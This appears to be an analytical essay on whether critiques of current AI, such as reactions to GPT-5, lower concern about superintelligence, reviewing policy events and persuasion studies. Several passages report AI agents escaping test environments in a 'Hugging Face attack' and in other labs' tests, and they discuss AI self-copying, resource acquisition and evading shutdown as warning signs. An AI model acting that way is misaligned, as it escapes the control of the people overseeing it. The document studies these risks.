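Lovely also asked New Scientist's reporter, Alex Wilkins, which tests showed smaller gains. One was HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 got nothing right, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points were left. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

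Those who were disappointed still had some evidence for their view. METR had just found that AI agents often write code that passes automatic tests but needs more work before anyone can use it, as Transformer reported. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025's models were much more useful than 2024's. LessWrong user tdko pointed out that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models.

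Another commenter there saw that figure as strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. In November, METR estimated that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes at 50% reliability, so its 80% horizon must have been shorter. People who had expected progress along that curve therefore deserved to lose some credibility. But GPT-5 was weak evidence of a stall, and progress continued. METR considered the new model to be on trend, and time horizons kept growing through 2026.

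Lovely also accused the Financial Times of misrepresenting Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy. The paper quoted Brundage as saying that it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications instead of abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next point, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" and that what we see today is very limited compared with what is coming. As a result, the article seemed to support a view close to the opposite of his. After Brundage posted the full quotation on X, the paper changed the article but, according to Lovely, didn't mention the change in a correction.

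### What Sacks got right

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces Sacks's whole post, which is more careful than its most famous line. Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in AI models and warned that the situation could change. He was right that five American companies were competing closely and that none had used AI to leave the others behind, so people who had predicted a single runaway leader by 2025 were wrong. He was also right that this competition made it harder for one company, perhaps together with a government, to control everyone's access to AI.

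The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post, was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme utopian and destructive scenarios. One could therefore accept Sacks's argument without thinking GPT-5 was a failure.

The argument has two serious gaps. Sacks reasoned that companies could not keep overtaking each other if one had achieved rapid take-off. Their overtaking each other shows only that take-off had not happened yet. Companies might well be level in 2025 whether or not one was going to pull far ahead in 2028, so their being level is weak evidence of which will happen.

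The second gap is that AI can escape control even if no model is far ahead. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. Such a balance works only if each AI remains loyal to its human partners, which people with long-term concern doubt. Close competition may even increase the danger by giving every company a reason to shorten its safety testing.

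### Did the disappointment change policy?

Lovely warned that the story that AI progress had stalled was having "real policy consequences", and wrote that Sacks's post came shortly before President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American export controls. However, the dates show that the post did not come before the decision.

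| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The US government requires a licence for H20 sales to China, which halts them |
| July 14 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant licences |
| July 15 | Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defend the reversal |
| August 6 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 8 | An official confirms that the Commerce Department has begun issuing licences |
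| August 9 | Sacks writes that the doomers were wrong |
| August 12 | The New Yorker publishes Newport's article |

Nvidia announced the government's assurance more than three weeks before GPT-5's release, when only OpenAI and its testers could have been disappointed by the model. Reuters' *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* reported that the licences began a day after the release, but there are better explanations for the timing. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* reported that turmoil at the Commerce Department's export bureau had stalled thousands of applications. According to Reuters, Nvidia had also complained of the delay, and the licences started within two days of Huang's meeting with Trump.

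The reasons officials gave in July were about trade and market share. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), Sacks said the sales would take business from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also said the US had promised the chips in a deal for Chinese magnets, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip". China's trade ministry disputed this and said Washington had acted on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The security analyst Geoff Gertz called this "wild" because the chips either endangered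 national security or did not, according to Oelofse's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (2025).

Lovely also cited a think-tank researcher who told the Financial Times that the administration was now helping other countries adopt American AI, probably because it no longer thought a sudden take-off was likely. That may be true, since a government that expected superintelligence within two years would have good reason to keep its best chips at home. But the administration had already made AI exports official policy in its AI Action Plan in July, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records. If officials had stopped believing in a sudden take-off, they had done so before GPT-5 was released.

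An effect on later decisions is harder to rule out. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 chip, again as part of an effort to compete with Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Officials who believed that AGI was far away may have found this easier to approve. However, the same argument about Huawei had been enough for them in July, so the decision can be explained without GPT-5.

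The GPT-5 launch may have affected attention in Washington more than it affected any particular policy. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate who didn't share the view that GPT-5 was a failure, was struck by how widely that view had spread there. Transformer predicted, only about a week after the release, that preparing for transformative AI would come to seem less urgent and that people like Sacks would feel a false sense of security. Kasten's remark is one person's impression, and neither it nor Transformer's early prediction shows that anyone cancelled or postponed preparations.

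### A bad product or good critics?

Transformer blamed OpenAI for much of the reaction to GPT-5. People expected a model with that name to be much larger than GPT-4 and trained with far more computing power, but OpenAI gave the name to a refinement of existing models. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name to o3, an earlier reasoning model. If so, the public mood depended heavily on a marketing decision, since every technical criticism of LLMs would have been just as accurate whichever model had the name.

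Critics did help to turn a bad launch into a forecast that AI might stop improving. The launch alone did not imply this, but Newport offered a reason to think it might happen. GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their abilities to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. After GPT-4, Newport wrote, companies found that more pretraining brought smaller gains, so they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning up a car instead of building a better one. He concluded that, at least for now, people could safely turn their attention from the industry's increasingly hyperbolic claims to "things that matter more in your life".

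This was a serious technical argument, and it was right that companies had changed how they improved their models. The mistake was to assume that post-training could bring only small gains. Newport was mainly answering promises about jobs and PhD-level ability, not warnings of catastrophe, but a reader who took the advice would probably have stopped paying attention to both. One of Newport's readers objected to the title because LLMs might stop improving even if AI as a whole did not.

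Marcus's New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, was easier to misread. He wrote that AGI by 2027 now seemed unlikely and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. He thought AGI was roughly eight to fifteen years away, which most people would consider alarmingly soon, but the essay didn't mention this estimate. Its readers could easily have concluded that he expected AGI in the distant future or never.

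Disappointment with GPT-5 could also make people more worried. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* urged Congress to hold companies legally accountable for hype. It also called the possibility that the skeptics were wrong "even more alarming", because a company that couldn't manage a product launch would then be building the most powerful technology in history.

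Still, the argument that AI's mistakes show its limits was common enough that people who advise governments prepared answers to it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* lists questions that came up in conversations with policymakers and experts and in published work, including whether AI's basic mistakes will surely limit its potential and whether AI is reaching fundamental limits. The list doesn't show how many policymakers asked these questions, or how many had already decided on the answer.

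### Newport's case for intervention

Newport returned to the subject in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport's reply is a good test of whether rejecting the long-term concern leads people to recommend doing nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. If it is, it needs many technical innovations, and larger LLMs won't supply them.
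2. The companies answer that their models will discover the innovations themselves. This is an old idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.
3. The warnings of extinction are therefore fantasy.
4. But people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence care less about the damage they do on the way.
5. The companies are too committed to this belief to reform themselves, so outsiders must intervene.

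Newport's main evidence for the fourth step is the Hugging Face attack. Millions of programmers use LLM agents with few problems. In Newport's view, OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let a large number of agents loose because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping that one will go long enough without crashing to win a competition. He expects more harm of this kind, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks all of it is avoidable.

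The second step is the weakest. Companies now measure how much of their research AI does, and METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding that research up, so self-improving AI is no longer only a trope. This doesn't prove that AI will discover everything superintelligence needs, but Newport would have to explain why the acceleration will stop. The third step also requires that no other method could work, which cannot be established from the limits of LLMs.

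The fourth step could be true even if Newport is wrong about superintelligence. People who think they are in a race for the most important technology ever may well take risks they would otherwise avoid. But ideology may not be the main cause. Newport acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public. One reader objected that agents had also escaped from tests run by Meta and by the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so two unusually strange companies could not be the whole problem.

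Newport's position counts as dismissal under the definition used here, because he treats the risk from superintelligence as deserving no attention. Yet he recommends that outsiders restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which many people with long-term concern also want. This goes further than his advice in August 2025, which was to look away. His opinion of LLMs had hardly changed in the meantime, but the companies' behaviour had given him a new reason to worry.

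This agreement would not extend to every policy. Newport would be satisfied if the companies followed ordinary safety procedures and concentrated on useful products. Someone who fears loss of control would want to know whether those procedures could contain a much more capable system. Newport also reassures readers that slowing these companies would not affect other kinds of AI research, which is a serious drawback for anyone who, like Byrnes, expects the most dangerous AI to come from a different method.

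### Skepticism as a political tool

Newport's motives seem straightforward, but people may voice the same doubts for other reasons. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicized skepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else. Because the distinction concerns purpose rather than accuracy, either kind of claim can be true or false, and a single statement can serve both purposes.

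Tobacco is the most notorious precedent. From the 1950s, cigarette companies told the public and government officials that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Doubt was enough to delay regulation, so the companies didn't need to prove that smoking was safe. Industries and opponents of regulation later used the same strategy on acid rain, global warming and chemicals that damage the nervous system. Scientists at the oil company ExxonMobil confirmed that the climate was changing while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it.

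Baum's other precedent, nanotechnology, involves protecting a field rather than a product. Some people predicted molecular machines with astonishing powers, while most researchers did more modest work on very small materials and devices. Researchers in such a field may disown the grand predictions to protect their reputation and funding. AI researchers had a similar motive. After early promises failed, a critical report in 1973 led Britain's Science Research Council to slash its support for AI. An academic who remembered this might call superintelligence a fantasy partly to prevent another round of hype and cuts.

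In 2018 Baum found hints of politicized skepticism about superintelligence, but nothing like the campaigns on tobacco or climate. Skeptics weren't buying advertisements, and they rarely attacked people who disagreed with them. Etzioni once included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but later apologised. Of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed concern about its risks. Baum was suspicious of some corporate leaders, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, but had no proof of their motives.

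Baum nonetheless thought such a campaign could work unusually well. The experts on superintelligence include the people who might build it, a conflict of interest like that of tobacco farmers if they were also the leading experts on cancer. Many computer scientists already sincerely doubted superintelligence, and others could use their writing dishonestly. The uncertainty is also hard to resolve, since nobody can safely build a dangerous superintelligence to see what happens.

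The Sacks post plausibly had mixed purposes. In it, Sacks makes a real argument about how AI is developing, but he also promotes open-source models, celebrates America's position in a race with China and warns that "Trust & Safety" teams could become tools of government censorship. He was an official defending a policy of rapid development, so the failure of doomer predictions was convenient for him. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved it.

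There is much less evidence of an industry campaign in 2025 and 2026. Companies usually made other arguments when they lobbied. Huang told officials that export controls would push Chinese developers to build their own chips, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. According to Transformer, OpenAI suggested that California should treat it as complying with state law because it had already signed agreements such as the EU's code of practice. Neither argument depends on AI being weak. Lobbyists also work in private, so a campaign could exist without leaving much public record.

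AI companies have an obvious reason to avoid such a campaign. Cigarette companies could deny that their product killed people and still sell it, but AI companies raise money by promising that theirs will soon transform the world. Baum expected companies to cast doubt mainly on the risks of superintelligence while promoting its benefits, which would suit them better than claiming that it can't exist. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, did find AI leaders speaking less about AGI after GPT-5. Altman, who in January had been confident about how to build it, now said the term was not useful. This may have been meant to calm regulators, but a company that had just disappointed its customers also had good reason to lower their expectations.

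### The climate "hiatus"

The argument over GPT-5 resembles an earlier one about global warming. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Earth's surface warmed by about 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade from 1951 to 2012. Opponents of climate policy used this observed slowdown to argue that global warming had stopped, and many scientists began writing about a "pause" or "hiatus". The surface then warmed quickly, and 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record.

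The starting year, 1998, was exceptionally hot because of an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, so temperatures after it were bound to look flat for a while. People who compared GPT-5 with the best models of the previous few months made a similar mistake. They were right that GPT-5 was only slightly better, but the period was too short to reveal the trend.

In *Seepage* (2015), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked why climate scientists had adopted the term "hiatus" for a slowdown in warming that was not unusual compared with earlier fluctuations. They suggested that outside pressure had affected how scientists discussed their own results. Scientists whom opponents call alarmists may understate their findings to avoid fitting the stereotype. They may also overestimate how many people share their opponents' view, or assume that propaganda influences everyone except themselves.

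Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed these mechanisms as likely but did not measure them in climate scientists. If the mechanisms do operate in the AI field, they could push people in either direction. A researcher who fears being called a "doomer" may play down a real danger. The artist who described skeptics apologising for their doubts in AI policy meetings complained of the opposite pressure, which could lead people to exaggerate what AI can do.

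The comparison fails in an important respect, because climate scientists had an established physical theory. Laboratory experiments show that greenhouse gases trap heat, and measurements showed that the oceans kept absorbing heat while the surface warmed slowly. Scientists could therefore explain the slowdown and predict that it would end. No comparable theory explains why METR's time horizon keeps doubling or predicts when it will stop. The doubling is a pattern in past data, so a few years without improvement would be much stronger evidence against it than a slow decade was against global warming.

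Rising temperatures also cause damage directly, whereas a longer time horizon is not itself harmful. People who expect a catastrophe must also argue that more capable AI would pursue bad goals and that nobody could stop it. Baum, too, contrasted the simple physics behind climate projections with the difficulty of defining intelligence, and doubted that scholars would reach similar agreement about superintelligence. Yampolskiy's comparison between AI skepticism and climate denial is therefore fair as a warning about how people can exploit doubt, but unfair if it implies that skeptics are rejecting settled science.

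### Do the warnings serve interests too?

Critics of long-term concern have their own version of Baum's argument. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, such as Altman and Elon Musk. He argues that by presenting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, they justify enormous investments, weak oversight and control by a few companies. If superintelligence is coming anyway, each company can also claim that it must move faster than its less careful rivals.

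O'Sullivan thinks the real victims of this story are people whom AI already harms. Amazon uses software to set warehouse workers' routes and penalise those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of violence and child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. O'Sullivan argues that governments neglect these problems while setting up task forces on hypothetical ones. Philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have paid for much of the research on superintelligence. O'Sullivan attributes the spread of the idea to their money and access rather than to agreement among experts.

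O'Sullivan also cites the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board answered to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit humanity. But staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set its mission aside when it conflicted with profit. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly suggests that police and armies could use claims about superintelligent machines to avoid responsibility for life-and-death decisions.

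These are good reasons to distrust a company that says only it can save the world. They aren't evidence that superintelligence is impossible or safe, and O'Sullivan mostly avoids claiming that they are. He even credits early theorists of superintelligence with clarifying questions about control. He asks who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming, and someone could benefit from that belief whether or not it is true.

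Some evidence also fits badly with the idea that warnings protect companies. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models. But those are the companies that supposedly gain from the warnings, and the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required them to share safety information with the government. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would also have cost the laboratories money. O'Sullivan's theory explains Altman's warnings better than it explains those of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks.

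The events of August 2025 show that reassurance can be profitable too. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from selling chips to China, and the US government had arranged to take a share. Both would have found the sales harder to defend if most people had believed that China might use such chips to build a superintelligence within a few years. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because OpenAI gains from them should discount Sacks's reassurances similarly, and then examine both men's arguments.

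## What do experiments and forecasting studies show about how people react?

The officials who declared the doomers wrong after GPT-5's release may have already thought so before it. To find out whether criticism of today's AI changes minds, researchers would have to give some people an accurate critique of its limitations, give others something else to read, and compare their answers afterwards. They would have to ask separately about belief in the long-term risk, trust in the people who warn of it, and support for precautions.

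No published experiment seems to have tested whether critiques of today's AI make people less concerned about superintelligence. Researchers have tested warnings about AI, rebuttals of those warnings, and people's reactions to errors by much simpler algorithms. These studies offer clues about the likely results of a direct test, but they can't replace one.

### Arguments in front of an audience

The closest thing to a direct test is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In this survey, the research group showed Americans arguments that AI is dangerous and recorded whether their estimates of the risk changed. People who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them, according to Pulse Augur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. People who saw no counterarguments were slightly more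 likely to raise theirs, and the average increase was 1.3%.

After seeing that counterarguments could reverse the result, one reader of AI Impacts suspected that people were partly responding to the mere existence of a counterargument. The reader suggested adding a reply to each one to see whether the effect disappeared. If the suspicion is right, a critique of present AI might reassure people without giving them a good reason. But these counterarguments disputed AI risk directly, and a critique of present AI's limitations may never mention that risk. The answers also depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons, so a change of 1.3% is too small to take seriously.

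Larger changes followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

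Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered it and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates. This isn't strong evidence, because there was no control group, the speaker helped write the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Still, if newcomers are also the easiest people to reassure, a critique in a newspaper could reduce concern more than the same critique in a technical journal.

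Kestin raised objections, but nobody on stage argued the other side. The Munk Debate in June 2023 had two speakers on each side of the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it, partly by pointing to the limits of AI. According to von Wendt's summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible but important elements were still missing, and that people would keep it under control.

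Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution, and 92% said they might change their minds. Accounts of the second vote differ. The video of the debate shows 61% in favour. A commenter on von Wendt's post later copied a final count of 64% from the organiser's page, which at that time listed a 4% gain for the opponents. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, also gives 4%, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now lists a swing of 3%. Rounding is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two swings. For example, 67.4% and 63.6% round to 67% and 64%, which are three points apart, but the exact difference of 3.8 points rounds to four.

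Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that was the net change. The swing would also have been three points if 20% had turned against the resolution and 17% had turned in favour of it.

The vote is weak evidence about how critiques affect people. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organiser asked for votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. Even a random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three points, and the people who answered the email were not a random sample. The opponents also used many arguments besides the limits of AI, and the vote does not show which of them mattered.

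### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI already does. This is the reverse of the worry considered here, and it has been tested much better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

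Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

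The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all had been false, about three would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
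| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that warnings of catastrophe don't systematically distract people from present harms, and their evidence supports this.

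Accounts of present AI could still reduce long-term concern. A warning about extinction gives readers no reason to think that biased hiring software is rare, so it would be odd if they worried less about bias after reading one. But a report that AI fails at simple puzzles does seem to give them a reason to think superintelligence is far away, and they could easily draw that conclusion.

The participants who read only about immediate risks are more relevant to this question. The main article gives regression results only for the existential headlines, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether stories about bias made people less worried about extinction. That would still not test the effect of critiques about AI's limitations. A system that spreads convincing misinformation is harmful because it works well, so someone could read about it without concluding that AI is weak. The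 three ratings also don't include trust in the people who warn of catastrophe.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. Half were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. The other half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

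The main question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes overstate how far the participants persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

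Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said they would respond to such a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if several years of progress passed without one. But learning whether this had happened by 2030 would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

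An example in the report shows why even striking evidence can have so little effect. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a certain alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate will rise to 3.37%, and otherwise it will fall to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the starting estimate:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

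The event would more than triple this person's estimate and still leave it far below 20%.

Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities and near-term economic effects mattered less to both sides. A report that a model cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi would therefore probably have changed few minds in this group. A convincing report that AI agents cannot evade shutdown would have been more relevant, because they would need to do that to take over. The Hugging Face attack came closer to the demonstration the skeptics had asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, although OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

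The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned put it at 88%. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% among the concerned. They disagreed about the speed of change. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

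Many of the skeptics found even their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. If a critique persuaded concerned people to adopt the skeptics' estimates, they might still favour precautions.

The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the limits of adversarial collaboration. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the same outcome for FRI's earlier, larger tournament, where neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

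Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants relied mainly on arguments and forecasts. FRI also chose people because they strongly disagreed, and most had thought about the subject for a long time, so their reluctance to change their minds is weak evidence of how someone would react to first reading about the question in a newspaper.

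By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, so its forecasts of AI progress could be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred, and experts had given it 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Later forecasters did better on AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

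FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. A skeptic who was wrong about the Olympiad deserves less trust about how fast AI will improve, but that mistake alone is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### What makes people act

Support for precautions depends on more than belief. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make Americans more likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

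Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because people had to choose between messages, the results show that other messages persuade more people than warnings of extinction do, not that those warnings persuade nobody. The researchers also measured what people said would persuade them, not how they acted.

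Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI, and their paper recommends the strategy that the results support. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope such warnings would work on everyone. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but admit that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

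Polling suggests that the general public already pays little attention to superintelligence, so critiques can't reduce it much. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few seem to treat it as a priority. If a critique reduces attention to superintelligence, the effect may therefore matter more among officials, journalists and funders than among voters.

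### Seeing an algorithm err

Research on simple algorithms comes closer to showing how people react to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict things such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their pay either to a human's forecasts or to those of a statistical model. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

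The finding gives some support to the worry about critiques of AI's limitations, since people who see a machine err can lower their opinion of it more than the evidence warrants. But in later experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019). Distrust seems to depend on seeing the mistakes, and critiques show people those mistakes.

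But distrusting a forecasting model doesn't by itself make someone feel safe from superintelligence. They would also have to assume that future systems will have the same weaknesses, and that a weak system can't be dangerous. They could just as easily decide that a machine that makes silly mistakes should never control anything important, and support stricter rules. These experiments can't show which reaction is more common, because they measured whether people would use a model, not whether they feared future ones.

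### The missing experiment

A direct test would not be hard to run. All participants would first read the same short warning about superintelligence from a named researcher, so that they had someone to trust or distrust. Each would then read one of four randomly assigned texts of about the same length.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | An article that has nothing to do with AI |
| Critique | An accurate report of tasks that current AI agents fail at, with no mention of the future |
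| Critique with scope statement | The same report, plus a sentence in which its author says what the finding does not show |
| Progress | An accurate report of tasks that AI agents have recently become able to do |

The progress report would show whether readers treat AI news as evidence in both directions. If the report raised concern about as much as the critique lowered it, the news as a whole might leave concern roughly unchanged.

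The questions should separate timing from danger, as Byrnes does. Participants would say when they expect AI to become much more capable than humans, and how likely people would be to lose control of such an AI if it existed. They would also say how much they would trust the same researcher's next warning, a question researchers have asked after false alarms about other dangers. They would then divide a small sum of real money between AI safety research and other causes, because giving up money is better evidence of support than a rating. The organisers would repeat the questions a month later.

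Another group could help measure how much of any change is justified. Its members would estimate the chance of dangerous superintelligence before and after reading the critique, and say how much more likely such a critique would be to appear if superintelligence were never going to arrive. Suppose a reader starts at 20%, or odds of one to four, and says the critique would be 1.5 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall to one to six, or about 14%. If the reader's estimate drops to 8%, about half of the fall is not justified by the reader's own answers.

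To refute the worry, the organisers would have to do more than fail to find an effect, since a small study could easily miss one. They should decide in advance how small a fall would be too small to matter. A reasonable choice is 0.1 standard deviations. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, that is roughly a third of the effect that Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines had in their first experiment. With 2,000 people in each of the four main groups, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups would be:

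1.96 × √(2/2,000) ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

An experiment with 8,000 people across four groups would be smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's. If critiques had no effect, it would have a nearly 90% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.1 on any one question.

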